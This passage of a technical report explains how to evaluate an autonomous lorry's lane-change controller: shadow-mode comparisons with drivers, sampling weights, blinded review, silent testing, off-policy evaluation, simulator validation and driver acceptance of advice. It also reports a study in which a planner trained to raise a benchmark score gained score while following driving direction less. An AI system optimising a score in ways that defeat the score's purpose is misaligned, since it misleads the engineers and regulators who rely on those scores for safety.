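| Only the driver | 1,500 | 1,500 | 30 |
| Only the controller | 1,500 | 1,500 | 30 |
| Neither | 94,500 | 900 | 1,890 |
| **Agreement rate** | 97% | 25% | 97% |
| **Recall** | 62.5% | 6.25% | 62.5% |

The short records show the true agreement rate, so nobody would report 25% by mistake. The same distortion is harder to spot in rates that only full recordings can show, such as how often spray blinds the radar or the controller picks a gap that is too small. These faults will look far more common in the triggered recordings than they really are. The triggers will also miss any fault that leads to neither a disagreement nor hard braking.

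The random sample gives honest rates but contains few rare events, so the company needs both. It can combine them by giving each recording a weight of one divided by its chance of upload:

Estimated total = Σ *yᵢ* / *pᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is 1 if recording *i* shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the lorry would upload that recording. A disagreement always triggers an upload, so it counts once. An agreement without hard braking had a one in 50 chance of being uploaded, so it stands for 50 such moments. The formula works only if the lorry picks the random moments regardless of what is happening, and if the company keeps track of uploads that fail. Otherwise, if a lorry loses its connection in the hills, hill driving will be missing from the sample.

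Reis and colleagues criticise fixed triggers for a different reason. A rule that evaluates each moment in isolation takes no account of how many similar moments the fleet has already uploaded, so it cannot control the balance of the dataset. They propose that vehicles compare each new moment with a summary of the data collected so far, and keep it if it brings the dataset closer to a stated target. This makes sense for training, but it would make the chance of upload change from day to day. To use the data for a promotion decision, the company would have to log that chance every time or keep a separate random sample at a fixed rate. The separate sample is simpler and less prone to error.

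### Why the driver's decision is not the truth

On 24 April 2026, a Waymo test car drove through a police cordon in Harlesden, London, where officers were investigating a double stabbing. Ride AI's *Robotaxi Moneyball* reports that a human was driving, that Waymo suspended the driver, and that the company's analysis suggests the car would have stopped in autonomous mode. If so, a shadow comparison would have counted the software's correct decision as a disagreement. (The analysis is Waymo's own, and describes something that never happened.)

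More often, the driver and the controller make different choices that are both safe. Su gives the example of a driver who coasts to save fuel where the software would not. One lorry driver may overtake a slow caravan while another waits behind it, so even a perfect controller could not match both. The company needs to know how often drivers match each other before it can say whether a 62.5% match rate is low.

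*DriveAgent-R1* (2025), a study of an AI model that plans driving manoeuvres, tested three licensed drivers, each with over two years' experience, on recorded scenes. The drivers were given the car's speed and a navigation instruction with each scene, and predicted four manoeuvres covering the next 8 seconds. Their average accuracy became the human benchmark. But each driver saw a different third of the scenes, so the test couldn't show how often two drivers choose the same manoeuvre in the same scene. The invented company should show the same recordings to several of its drivers. If they match only 70% of one another's lane changes, the controller's 62.5% is not far below what a human driver would score.

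The driver and the controller can also make the same mistake. A motorcyclist may be in the driver's blind spot while dirt covers the radar on that side, so both choose to pull out and the log records a match. A controller trained on drivers' behaviour is especially likely to reproduce their bad habits, which raises the agreement rate. Some software faults don't show up in decisions. Su describes perception software that briefly misses an object and a later processing step that fills the gap, so the vehicle's planned path looks normal.

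Su quotes an engineer who suggests a quick way to assign fault. A large difference between the driver and the software probably means the driver has made a mistake, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake, while a small one probably means the software has something to learn. This rule may work for warning drivers about the wrong pedal, but it would be dangerous for deciding whether to promote a controller. A controller that swerves towards a lorry it hasn't detected also differs greatly from the driver, and under this rule the driver would be considered at fault.

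### Reviewing all four cells

People therefore have to judge the decisions from the recordings. The company's threshold sheet already requires two reviewers who don't know which choice was the controller's. A recording that runs too long would show them what the driver did, so each clip should stop when the driver or the controller first chose to move, or at the end of the 10 seconds if neither did. Each reviewer then rates one proposed action, such as "move left behind the white van", as safe or dangerous. If reviewers saw the two choices side by side, they could tell when the driver and controller agreed, and might judge those choices less carefully. When the two choices differ, reviewers should rate them at separate times, in a shuffled order.

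The reviewers should be experienced lorry drivers or instructors from outside the development team. They rate each clip independently, and a third reviewer settles any disagreement. The company can also use kappa to check how far the reviewers agree. It can mix in clips of real near misses to see whether the reviewers catch them.

The company's review covers all 3,000 disagreements, the 1,000 agreements with hard braking, and a random sample of the rest. One in 50 would give only 48 of the remaining clips where both changed lanes, so the company raises the rate for those to one in four. The invented results are:

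| Group | Decision points | Reviewed | Dangerous controller choices found | Estimate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the controller changes lanes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 31 | 31 |
| Only the driver changes lanes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7 | 7 |
| They agree, with hard braking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| Both change lanes, no hard braking | 2,400 | 600 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither changes lanes, no hard braking | 93,600 | 1,872 | 0 | 0 |
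| **Total** | 100,000 | 6,472 | 45 | 48 |

In each of the seven dangerous choices in the second row, the controller would have stayed in lane when it needed to move over, for example beside a car that was running out of slip road.

The sheet allows 50 dangerous choices among the disagreements, and the reviewers found 38, none of them towards a motorcyclist, so the controller passes. But the company derived the limit of 50 from all 2,000,000 km, not only from the moments when the driver and the controller disagreed. The fairer figure is 48, only 2 below the limit. The company should record that it made this mistake when it wrote the sheet, and apply the limit to the total when it tests fresh data.

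The fifth row shows no dangerous choices in 1,872 clips, but that is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 150 in the whole group. That limit is probably too high, because the lorry did stay in lane at these points, and if staying had been dangerous, somebody would usually have braked hard and triggered an upload. The group could still include cases where staying in lane was dangerous but, by luck, nobody had to brake.

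Reviewers should also record the cause of each dangerous choice after rating it. Su describes how engineers trace an unexpected emergency stop. If the software predicted that a neighbouring vehicle would cut in and it didn't, the prediction was at fault. If the software braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, perception was at fault. Su calls disagreements caused by faulty perception "invalid data" because they waste the time of a team trying to improve decisions. They should still count when judging a promotion, because a lorry that pulls out after failing to detect a car can cause the same collision as one that detects the car and misjudges the gap.

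A plain count also treats hard braking and a likely collision as equal. Suppose that 35 of the 38 dangerous choices would have made someone brake hard and three would probably have caused a crash. If the company weights a probable crash as 20 times worse, the total is 35 + 3 × 20 = 95. A later version with 45 dangerous choices, all of the milder kind, would score 45 and be the better controller despite the higher count. The factor of 20 is a judgement, and a different factor could reverse a close comparison, so the company should choose it before the review and also publish the number of dangerous choices in each grade of severity. The separate limit for motorcyclists still applies.

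### Comparing with software instead of a driver

Where software already drives, developers can use its decisions as the reference. Software is more convenient than a human driver because it produces the same output each time from the same data, it can log its reasons, and engineers can rerun it on old recordings. It is especially good for checking whether an update has broken anything.

The old and new versions of a controller often share sensors, maps and code, so the old version is more likely than a human driver to make the same mistakes as the new one. Close agreement between the two versions shows only that they behave similarly. A human driver also has information that both versions lack, such as what the driver of the next lorry meant by flashing the headlights.

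The best reference planner depends on the scenario. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* ran three rule-based planners in simulation and compared them on the same scenes at the same moments. It then used closed-loop tests to choose the most reliable planner for each family of scenarios. One planner includes MOBIL, a lane-change rule designed to minimise the total braking caused by a lane change.

The invented lorries have no earlier software, but the company could run a simple rule like MOBIL silently beside the controller as a second reference. Reviewers should look first at clips where the driver and the rule both differ from the controller. When the controller and the rule agree but the driver differs, the driver may have seen something that the sensors missed. The rule would only help to sort the clips, because it can't establish whether the driver or the controller was right.

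### What developers have published

Tesla has described its use of shadow mode more than once but has published few results. Its letter to the California Department of Motor Vehicles covering the year to 1 December 2017, as reported by Automotive Testing Technology International, mentions hundreds of thousands of customers' cars testing features in shadow mode and billions of miles of driving data. Tesla had not tested any vehicle in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year, so it had no disengagements (moments when the software stops driving or a human takes over) to report. The letter doesn't give the number of comparisons, the share that disagreed, or how Tesla judged which decision was right. It also doesn't say how many of the miles were driven with a shadow feature running and how many only supplied data.

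In the next year's letter, which Electrek quoted, Tesla used "shadow mode" more loosely, to include receiving data about road situations it was targeting for training. This could happen without the car making any shadow decision, so miles in this looser sense of shadow mode need not involve any comparison.

Karpathy's 2021 talk is more detailed. Tesla was removing radar from its cars and wanted to show that cameras alone could judge the distance, speed and acceleration of objects. According to TechTalks, the team built a dataset of one million 10-second videos and spent four months developing its triggers. It ran the new network in shadow mode on customers' cars and compared the output with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Cadence's *tesla goes all in on vision* explains that Karpathy's "legacy stack" was the software version that also used radar, so the main comparison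 was with other software. The team corrected the errors it found, added data and repeated the process, completing seven rounds. According to Dynamically Typed, the team also adjusted the triggers in each round after watching what the network predicted.

IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports Karpathy's claim that the camera-only system significantly outperformed the earlier one. He showed several examples of this, but TechTalks reports no rate of agreement or error across the fleet. The team had also used radar data to check the labels that the network learned from, so the radar was not a fully independent reference. The rounds were to continue until the network became "incredibly good", which is too vague to test. After seven rounds of correcting the errors that the triggers found, only a fresh random sample could show how many they had missed. The talk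 was mainly about perceiving objects, so it is reasonable evidence for removing a sensor but little evidence about whether a controller chooses safe manoeuvres.

More recent publications have not filled these gaps. In March 2026, Uber launched AV Labs, a team to supply driving data to autonomous vehicle developers. The announcement, *Accelerating the world's autonomous future* (Guo, 2026), stresses that Uber's millions of trips per hour contain the rare scenes that developers lack. It describes plans for data mining, simulation and validation, but does not describe any comparison between drivers and software.

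*TriDrive* is a much smaller study and tests alerts instead of manoeuvres, but its procedure is a better model for the invented company. The researchers froze their plan for sampling and analysis on 12 September 2026 and finished annotating the 299 recorded clips on 21 September. They describe the work as an offline evaluation of recorded driving, not a trial with participants. They also disclose that one comparison was unfair. One system could not go below about 15 alerts an hour, so at the target of 10 an hour it ran at a higher rate than the systems it was compared with.

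## Estimating what would have happened if the controller had acted

At 1,500 of the invented company's decision points, the controller would have changed lanes but the lorry driver stayed in the lane. Often, the recording shows a car passing the lorry in the next lane, but we can't tell from it whether that car would have braked in time if the lorry had pulled out. The reviewers rated 31 of these lane changes as dangerous, based on the gaps and speeds at the moment of decision rather than on what followed.

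The company's threshold sheet requires an estimate of how many dangerous lane changes per million km the controller would have made without a supervisor. The recording is a good guide to what would have happened in the first second or so after the two decisions differ, because traffic can't change much in that time. Ten seconds later, the lorry would be in another lane, the cars behind it would have slowed, and the controller would be making its next decision in a situation the recording doesn't show.

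### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), a paper on software that learns by copying an expert. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst possible). The software departs from the expert's choice with an average probability of *ε* per step, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. Then:

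*J*(*c*) ≤ *J*(*h*) + *T*²*ε*

Here *J*(*h*) is the expert's expected total cost and *J*(*c*) is the software's. Once the software departs from the expert, it may enter situations the expert never encountered, where nobody has measured how it behaves. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The first departure can happen at any of *T* steps, with up to *T* steps remaining, which gives the *T*².

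For the invented lorry, suppose overtaking takes 30 seconds and the controller decides twice a second, so *T* = 60. If *ε* is 0.001 and each departure harms only its own step, the expected cost is 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 per overtake. The bound allows 60² × 0.001 = 3.6, 60 times as much.

Most lorries would recover long before the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) later showed that if the expert could recover from any single mistake with an extra penalty of at most *u*, the software's extra penalty is at most *uTε*, which grows in proportion to *T* rather than its square. But *ε* here is the error rate in the situations the software itself creates, and shadow mode cannot measure it.

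A controller that only changes lanes is less exposed to this problem than one that steers all the time, because a safely completed lane change leaves the lorry in an ordinary situation. The company still can't use its 3% disagreement as *ε*, because decisions several seconds apart can still count as a match.

### Running a virtual lorry beside the real one

One remedy is Wang's silent testing, in which a virtual vehicle runs beside the real one. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) credits the concept to Wachenfeld and Winner, who called it virtual assessment of automation in field operation.

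The virtual lorry starts with the real lorry's position and speed. It then follows the controller's decisions while the driver drives the real one. Once the two separate, the software has to convert each object's position, which the sensors measured from the real lorry:

*p*ᵥ = *R*(−*θ*)(*p*ᵣ − *d*)

Here *p*ᵣ is the object's position relative to the real lorry, *d* is the virtual lorry's position relative to the real one, and *R*(−*θ*) corrects for the angle *θ* between the two lorries' headings. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind the real lorry and 3.5 metres to its left, in the next lane. The virtual lorry has moved into that lane and is 5 metres ahead of the real one. If both lorries point straight down the road, the car is 45 metres directly behind the virtual lorry.

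The virtual lorry can't run for long, because the recorded traffic around it becomes less and less realistic. Wang therefore gives virtual vehicles a lifetime and a birth cycle. If the company starts a new virtual lorry every two seconds and deletes each one after ten, five will be running at any time. A short lifetime keeps the traffic realistic but may end before the consequences of a decision appear.

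Triggers based on a measure of how critical the scene is then pick out the moments worth keeping. A ring buffer, a memory that continually overwrites its oldest contents, still holds the seconds before the trigger fired. For a lane change, the company could measure how hard the car behind would have to brake:

*b* = *v*² / 2(*g* − *vt*)

Here *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the lorry, *g* is the gap, and *t* is the car driver's reaction time. A car that is 45 metres behind and travelling 40 km/h faster closes at 11.1 metres per second. If its driver reacts after one second, it has to brake at 1.8 m/s², which is mild. With a gap of 25 metres, it has to brake at 4.4 m/s², which would throw loose luggage forward.

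The conversion doesn't change how anyone else behaves. The driver of the car behind can't see the virtual lorry and won't brake for it, so the car reaches the lorry after about four seconds and drives through it. This shouldn't count as a collision, because mild braking would have prevented it. The real lorry's sensors may also be unable to detect something that the virtual lorry's would, such as a motorcycle hidden behind a van. The method is therefore much better for finding scenes to examine more closely than for counting crashes.

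The published tests fit this more modest use. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) illustrated the method with two simulated cases and one real one. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Storms and colleagues, 2024) reported field experiments with pedestrians crossing a road. Running several virtual vehicles at once from different starting states revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios, particularly ones where the software tended to detect objects that weren't there. The invented company could do the same by starting one virtual lorry 5 km/h faster than the real one and a second virtual lorry half a metre to the side.

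### Simulating how other drivers would have reacted

A second remedy, Passive HAD (for highly automated driving), gives the surrounding traffic a way to react. Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, set out four steps:

1. Combine the sensor data into a model of the scene, using later measurements to fill in earlier ones. If a van hides a motorcycle that appears two seconds later, the model can include it from the start.
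2. Use what each driver did next to work out what they intended, such as leaving at the next exit.
3. Start a simulation from the real scene, let the controller act, and simulate the other drivers' reactions from their intentions.
4. Search the results for errors by the controller, and count the distance that it drove safely.

The second step relies on hindsight, which a controller on the road doesn't have. Koenig and colleagues reported results for identifying intentions and assessing how critical a scene was, but these results don't show that the simulated reactions match real ones. *A Needle in a Haystack* describes a related approach that simulates traffic with models of road users' short-term behavior, and demonstrates it on lane changes.

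A driver's reactions are also hard to infer from their intention. The log may show that the driver behind meant to stay in lane and keep accelerating, but not how quickly they would have braked for a lorry that never pulled out. With the 25-metre gap, that driver would have to brake at 3.2 m/s² after reacting in half a second, 4.4 m/s² after one second and 7.4 m/s² after one and a half. If the company counts anything above 4 m/s² as hard braking, whether it judges the lane change dangerous depends on the reaction time it assumes.

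One response is to try a range of assumptions. *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness* (Zanardi, Censi and colleagues, 2023) does this for outsiders, such as insurers, who don't know how an automated vehicle makes its decisions. The method replays recorded episodes with other road users behaving badly, and defines the safety margin as the smallest misbehaviour that would cause a collision. Assuming the automated vehicle doesn't react gives a lower bound on the margin, and assuming the best possible reaction gives an upper bound.

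The invented company has the opposite problem, because it knows its controller but not the other drivers. It can still calculate a margin for each lane change, which is the longest the driver behind could take to react and still avoid the lorry. If the car can brake at 7 m/s², the margin is about 1.5 seconds for the 25-metre gap and 3.3 seconds for the 45-metre gap. The company can use these margins to rank the scenes without guessing about the particular driver, though the calculation assumes that the driver never speeds up to close the gap.

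The company then simulates 60 seconds of driving from each of its 100,000 decision points, with the controller in charge and nobody supervising. The runs are long enough to include lane changes that the controller makes late. These are the invented results:

| Other drivers' reaction time | Dangerous lane changes in 2,000,000 km | Per million km | Upper 95% confidence limit, per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
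| 0.5 seconds | 44 | 22 | 28 |
| 1 second | 64 | 32 | 39 |
| 1.5 seconds | 94 | 47 | 56 |

The pass mark is an upper limit of 50, so the controller passes with the two faster reaction times and fails with the slowest. The confidence limits allow only for chance variation in the counts, and the choice of reaction time affects the result more than that variation does. The company should have specified a reaction time in its threshold sheet.

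### Reweighting what drivers did

The third remedy needs no simulator. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of deciding would work from the recorded outcomes of another. It looks for moments when drivers happened to do what the controller would have done, and gives more weight to those where drivers rarely do it. The basic version, importance sampling, is:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *wᵢrᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = *π*_c(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) / *π*_h(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

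Here *rᵢ* is the outcome at decision point *i*, such as 1 if somebody had to brake hard and 0 if not. *π*_h(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) is the probability that a driver takes the recorded action *aᵢ* in situation *sᵢ*, and *π*_c is the same probability for the controller.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 decision points with a medium-sized gap. The controller would pull out at all of them, but drivers did so at only 20, or 2%. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and the 980 where the driver stayed get a weight of 0. If one of the 20 made another driver brake hard, the estimated rate of hard braking under the controller is 50/1,000, or 5%. A second such event would double it, so the estimate depends heavily on a few recordings.

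Now suppose that at 500 decision points the gap is so small that no driver ever pulled out, but the controller would pull out at all of them. Every recording shows a driver staying in lane, which the controller would never do here, so every weight is 0 and the estimated harm is also 0. The controller therefore gets a perfect score in the gaps that every driver thought too dangerous. Statisticians call the missing requirement overlap, which means that *π*_h must be above zero wherever *π*_c is. More logging will not fix the problem if drivers never take such gaps.

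This problem is worse for whole manoeuvres, because the weights for successive steps multiply. If drivers make the controller's choice 90% of the time at each step, only about 4% of 30-step recordings (0.9³⁰) match it throughout, and about 0.2% of 60-step recordings do.

The company also has to estimate *π*_h from its logs, because nobody knows it for human drivers, and drivers act on things the logs don't include. The 20 who pulled out may have done so because the driver behind waved them in. If so, their outcomes would be better than the controller's would have been in the other 980 cases.

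A common refinement, the doubly robust estimator, starts with a model's prediction of each outcome and uses the weighted recordings only to correct the model's errors. It makes better use of sparse data, but where drivers never took the controller's action, there are no recordings to correct the model, so the estimate depends entirely on the model's prediction.

Off-policy evaluation works best when some choices were random and the software logged their probabilities. In advisory mode, the display could delay a random tenth of its suggestions by two seconds, in traffic where either moment is safe. The company would then know the probabilities exactly and could learn whether later suggestions lead to more braking. This would help tune the timing of safe lane changes, but the company can't choose dangerous ones at random.

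### Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Because each remedy has gaps, a company might skip them and rely on the comparison with drivers. Researchers have tested whether that comparison is reliable by ranking the same software in open loop and in closed loop and checking whether the rankings match.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla and colleagues found that two models with the same prediction error on recorded data could differ dramatically in how well they drove in simulation. Choosing better recordings and error measures made the offline scores more informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other cases. The best open-loop entry in a 2023 challenge held by nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city driving, performed poorly in closed loop. On another dataset,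 nuScenes, a simple network matched the best open-loop results. Its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration, so it could copy what drivers usually do next without any information about the road.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results can differ. Open-loop tests put the software in situations the expert's driving led to, rather than those its own driving would create. They often penalise valid alternatives to the expert's choices, and the other road users usually don't respond to what the software does. Closed-loop results also depend on details that recordings may not contain, such as how the vehicle carries out a plan.

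Between the two kinds of test are several hybrids. *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts tests by who controls the other road users and where the tested vehicle's observations come from. The table below adds pseudo-simulation to its scheme:

| Test | Other road users | What the controller sees next |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Repeat their recorded movements | The recording, whatever it decided |
| Replay with simulated observations | Repeat their recorded movements | A simulated view from its new position |
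| Pseudo-simulation | Other vehicles react to its first plan by a simple rule | Ready-made views near where its first plan ended |
| Closed-loop simulation | React to it throughout | A simulated view at every step |

The distance between a planned path and the driver's path predicts little on its own about how well a system drives. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results for seven driving systems and compared this distance with the systems' scores in closed-loop simulation. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that systems with smaller distances always scored higher and 0 would mean no relationship. The seven pairs of figures they print give about −0.14 instead. Both correlations are weak, and seven systems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

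Scores that check for danger do better. The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) takes a planned path of a few seconds, simulates the vehicle following it through the recorded traffic, and calculates:

Score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 *TTC* + 2 *C* + 5 *EP*) / 12

*NC* falls to 0 or 0.5 if the vehicle causes a collision, and *DAC* falls to 0 if it leaves the road. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the closed-loop score for the eight systems that had both.

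But the collision term, the part of the score most relevant to the lorries, had a correlation of only 0.45, while progress alone reached 0.83. This is partly because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference to detect. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop, a drop the researchers attribute to its caution. A lorry company might still prefer it. The correlation of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that an open-loop score can predict how often a controller endangers people.

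Wang, Jiang and colleagues explain that open-loop tests can also make a narrow cut-in look safe, because the car behind keeps to its recorded path. In closed loop, that car may brake suddenly or swerve. They conclude that better scoring can reduce this problem but not remove it. The evidence on how much it matters is mixed, since *NAVSIM* had found that switching to reactive traffic in its closed-loop tests hardly changed the correlation. Other drivers' reactions may greatly affect a few dangerous lane changes without changing which system ranks first overall.

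*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the recent comparisons, covering 83 planners. Each planner first produced a 4-second plan from a real recording. It was then tested again from synthetic camera views, prepared beforehand, that showed the scene from other positions near where the human driver ended up. The final score multiplies the first result by a weighted average of the second results, with far more weight on the views closest to where the first plan ended. With 244 real starting points and 4,164 synthetic ones, the scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop simulation, against 0.83 for a single open-loop stage.

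This is a clear improvement, but the synthetic views extend only 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path, and a motorway lane is about 3.5 metres wide. The published method can therefore test whether a controller recovers from drifting, but it doesn't provide the views needed to test a controller that moves the lorry into the next lane when the human driver stayed in lane. The company would have to generate those views itself.

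Open-loop scores become less trustworthy once developers train on them. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, constructed 42 matched pairs of paths. In each pair, one path followed the correct direction and the other travelled the wrong way, for an average of 8.8 metres. The *NAVSIM* score differed by about 0.00002 because it gives no weight to direction. After developers trained a planner called ReCogDrive to raise the score, its score rose but it complied less with driving direction. Improvements could also reverse in closed loop when the researchers changed how the simulated vehicle carried out the plans. A fully loaded lorry follows a plan differently from an empty one, so the invented company has to simulate both.

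*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway work zones, is closer to the lorries' job and contains both real recordings and simulated scenes. In closed loop, two planners had overall scores only 0.02 apart, but one drove more aggressively while the other committed fewer infractions for the distance it covered. The real recordings could not have shown this trade-off, because the logged vehicle determines how far the planner gets.

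An open-loop score is more useful for comparing versions of the same controller. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work by Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families. The invented company could reasonably use its shadow logs to choose between versions 4.1 and 4.2, but it could not tell from either score whether the better version was safe enough to drive.

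### Simulating what follows a takeover

The best-known use of such estimates is in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall and colleagues, 2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. A trained operator was behind the wheel for nearly all of those miles. When an operator took over, Waymo could use the log up to that moment to simulate what its software would have done next. It also had to model how other road users would have responded.

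Waymo reported 47 contacts, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. Leaving out the simulated ones would have reduced the rate from 7.7 to 3.0 per million miles and made the software look much safer than Waymo believed it was. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. For the 29 simulated contacts, that assessment depends on the simulated speeds and reactions, which outsiders could not check.

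A takeover can also make the software look worse than it is. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test vehicle turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The safety operator took over, slowed down and let the other vehicle through. The platform simulated the scene from the moment of the takeover with the software still in control. In the simulation, the software completed the turn first with gentler braking, while the oncoming vehicle slowed to let it pass. The paper presents the takeover as inappropriate, but that conclusion depends on the simulated driver giving way, which the operator had no reason to count on.

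The invented controller hasn't driven yet, so there are no takeovers to simulate. The company can use the same method to simulate the lane changes proposed in the 3,200 suggestions that drivers did not accept. After promotion, it would need to simulate what would have happened without each intervention. Otherwise, a controller that supervisors had to correct every day could have the same clean record as one that never needed correction.

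### Checking the simulator against real outcomes

All these simulated results are only as reliable as the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. If it is easier than real driving, it misses failures that would really happen and creates false confidence. If it is harder, or wrong in some other way, it creates false alarms, and engineers look for faults that don't exist.

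The invented company has a good source of real outcomes in advisory mode. When a driver accepted a suggestion, the lorry did change lanes, and the recording shows how the car behind reacted. The company sets aside 2,000 of these lane changes that it didn't use to build the simulator. It simulates each one from the moment before the lorry moved, without giving the simulator access to what came next. Hard braking is too rare for a useful comparison, so it checks whether the car behind braked at more than 1 m/s²:

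| | Car really braked | Car didn't brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulator predicted braking** | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **Simulator predicted no braking** | 22 | 1,948 | 1,970 |
| **Total** | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The totals look fairly close, at 30 predicted and 40 real. But the simulator missed 22 of the 40 cases and raised 12 false alarms, so the company shouldn't rely on its verdict about any single lane change. The total is also too low by a quarter. Multiplying the earlier estimates by 40/30 raises the upper limit for a one-second reaction from 39 per million km to just over 50, and the controller no longer passes on that assumption either. (The correction is itself uncertain, since it comes from small counts.)

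When the totals don't match, the company needs to find out which part of the simulator is wrong. Wagner, Groh and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a simulation as a whole. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's physical response, and the computer that runs the software. For the lorries, the company could compare how long a loaded lorry takes to cross the lane line in reality and in simulation, and separately compare what the radar detects in spray. But a realistic radar image doesn't establish that the controller will make the same decision. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used more than one family of measures, such as vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

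In *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025) surveyed partners in a project that had run the same tests with a Volvo XC90 on a track and in simulation. The partners described sensor models that didn't match the hardware, sensor failures that left gaps in the data, and recordings that were hard to line up in time. Each scenario also had too few runs to draw statistically significant conclusions.

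The company should set pass marks for the simulator before it makes the comparison, as it does for the controller. The virtual testing protocol of Euro NCAP (2025), the European car-safety rating programme, includes an acceptance step for simulated data, and manufacturers may have to repeat the simulation if the data fails. If the simulator fails and a developer adjusts it, the developer should check it against lane changes that were not used in the adjustment, because it may now be accurate only for the 2,000 recordings.

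A bigger difficulty is that drivers accepted these 2,000 suggestions, so most of the gaps were comfortable, while the company mainly needs the simulator for gaps that drivers refused. Track tests can include smaller gaps, with instructors driving the car behind, but an instructor who knows that a lorry is about to pull out will react faster than someone on an ordinary journey. The company could measure more natural reactions by putting people who don't know the test's purpose in a driving simulator, though they may brake differently when they can't be hurt.

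Until the company has done this work, it has no good reason to choose the faster reaction times. The threshold sheet already specifies that, in this case, the controller stays in advisory mode while the company tests it further in closed loop.

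## What operators' acceptance of suggestions shows

In the invented trial, lorry drivers accepted 36,800 (92%) of the controller's 40,000 lane-change suggestions. Many of these acceptances don't seem to show professional approval of the controller's judgement, though the company might treat them that way. In shadow mode, drivers who couldn't see the controller's choices made only 62.5% of the lane changes it chose, which would be 25,000 out of 40,000. If traffic was similar in the two stages, the display led drivers to make about 11,800 lane changes that they would not have made on their own within ten seconds.

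Some of these were probably improvements, such as moving out before getting stuck behind a caravan, but others may have been pointless or dangerous. The acceptance rate would be 92% either way.

### Why drivers accept

A driver can accept a suggestion for at least five reasons, and only one of them is evidence in favour of the controller. The examples here are invented.

| Why the driver accepts | Example | What would help to identify it |
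|---|---|---|
| The suggestion is good | There is a slow vehicle ahead and a long gap in the next lane | The driver was already checking the mirror |
| The suggestion is harmless | The next lane is empty, but moving over gains nothing | No slower vehicle within 100 metres |
| The driver trusts the display | The driver accepts without looking behind | No glance at the mirror before the answer |
| Refusing takes effort | The display repeats a refused suggestion every 20 seconds | Acceptances that follow an earlier refusal |
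| Time is running out | The prompt is about to disappear | Answers bunched in the last second |

The design of the display affects how many suggestions count as accepted. In the invented lorries, a suggestion lapses if the driver does nothing, so a driver who is busy at a junction adds to the 3,200 that drivers did not accept. If the display treated no response as acceptance, the same driver would add to the acceptances. The company should log lapsed suggestions separately from refusals, because a driver who lets a dangerous suggestion lapse without noticing it has not caught an error.

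Drivers' acceptance of a suggestion is some evidence of its quality. In a simulator study, *Driver Compliance with Route Guidance Advice*, Bonsall and Joint (1991) found that drivers' acceptance of a suggested route closely followed objective measures of how good the route was. Acceptance also depended on how well drivers knew the roads, how reliable earlier advice had been, and whether other evidence, such as the behaviour of other drivers, supported the advice. Drivers have much less time to weigh these factors when changing lanes than when choosing a route.

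*Connected Vehicle Enabled Freeway Merge Management* (Smith, Park and Hayat, 2016) reports a test of lane-change advice on a track in Virginia, with drivers new to the system. Drivers followed the advice more often when the gap was medium or large than when it was small, so they were checking the traffic to some extent. But more of them followed a direct instruction to change lanes than followed a lower speed limit meant to encourage the same move. The invented company could therefore raise its acceptance rate without improving the controller, either by rewording the prompt or by running more lorries at night, when gaps are larger.

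### What to log for each suggestion

Response time is the easiest thing to record, but it is ambiguous on its own. A driver who accepts a suggestion after half a second may not have checked the mirror, or may have checked it before the prompt appeared and been about to move anyway. To tell these cases apart, the company needs to record where the driver looked, starting several seconds before the prompt. Even then, a driver can glance at the mirror without noticing a motorcycle in it.

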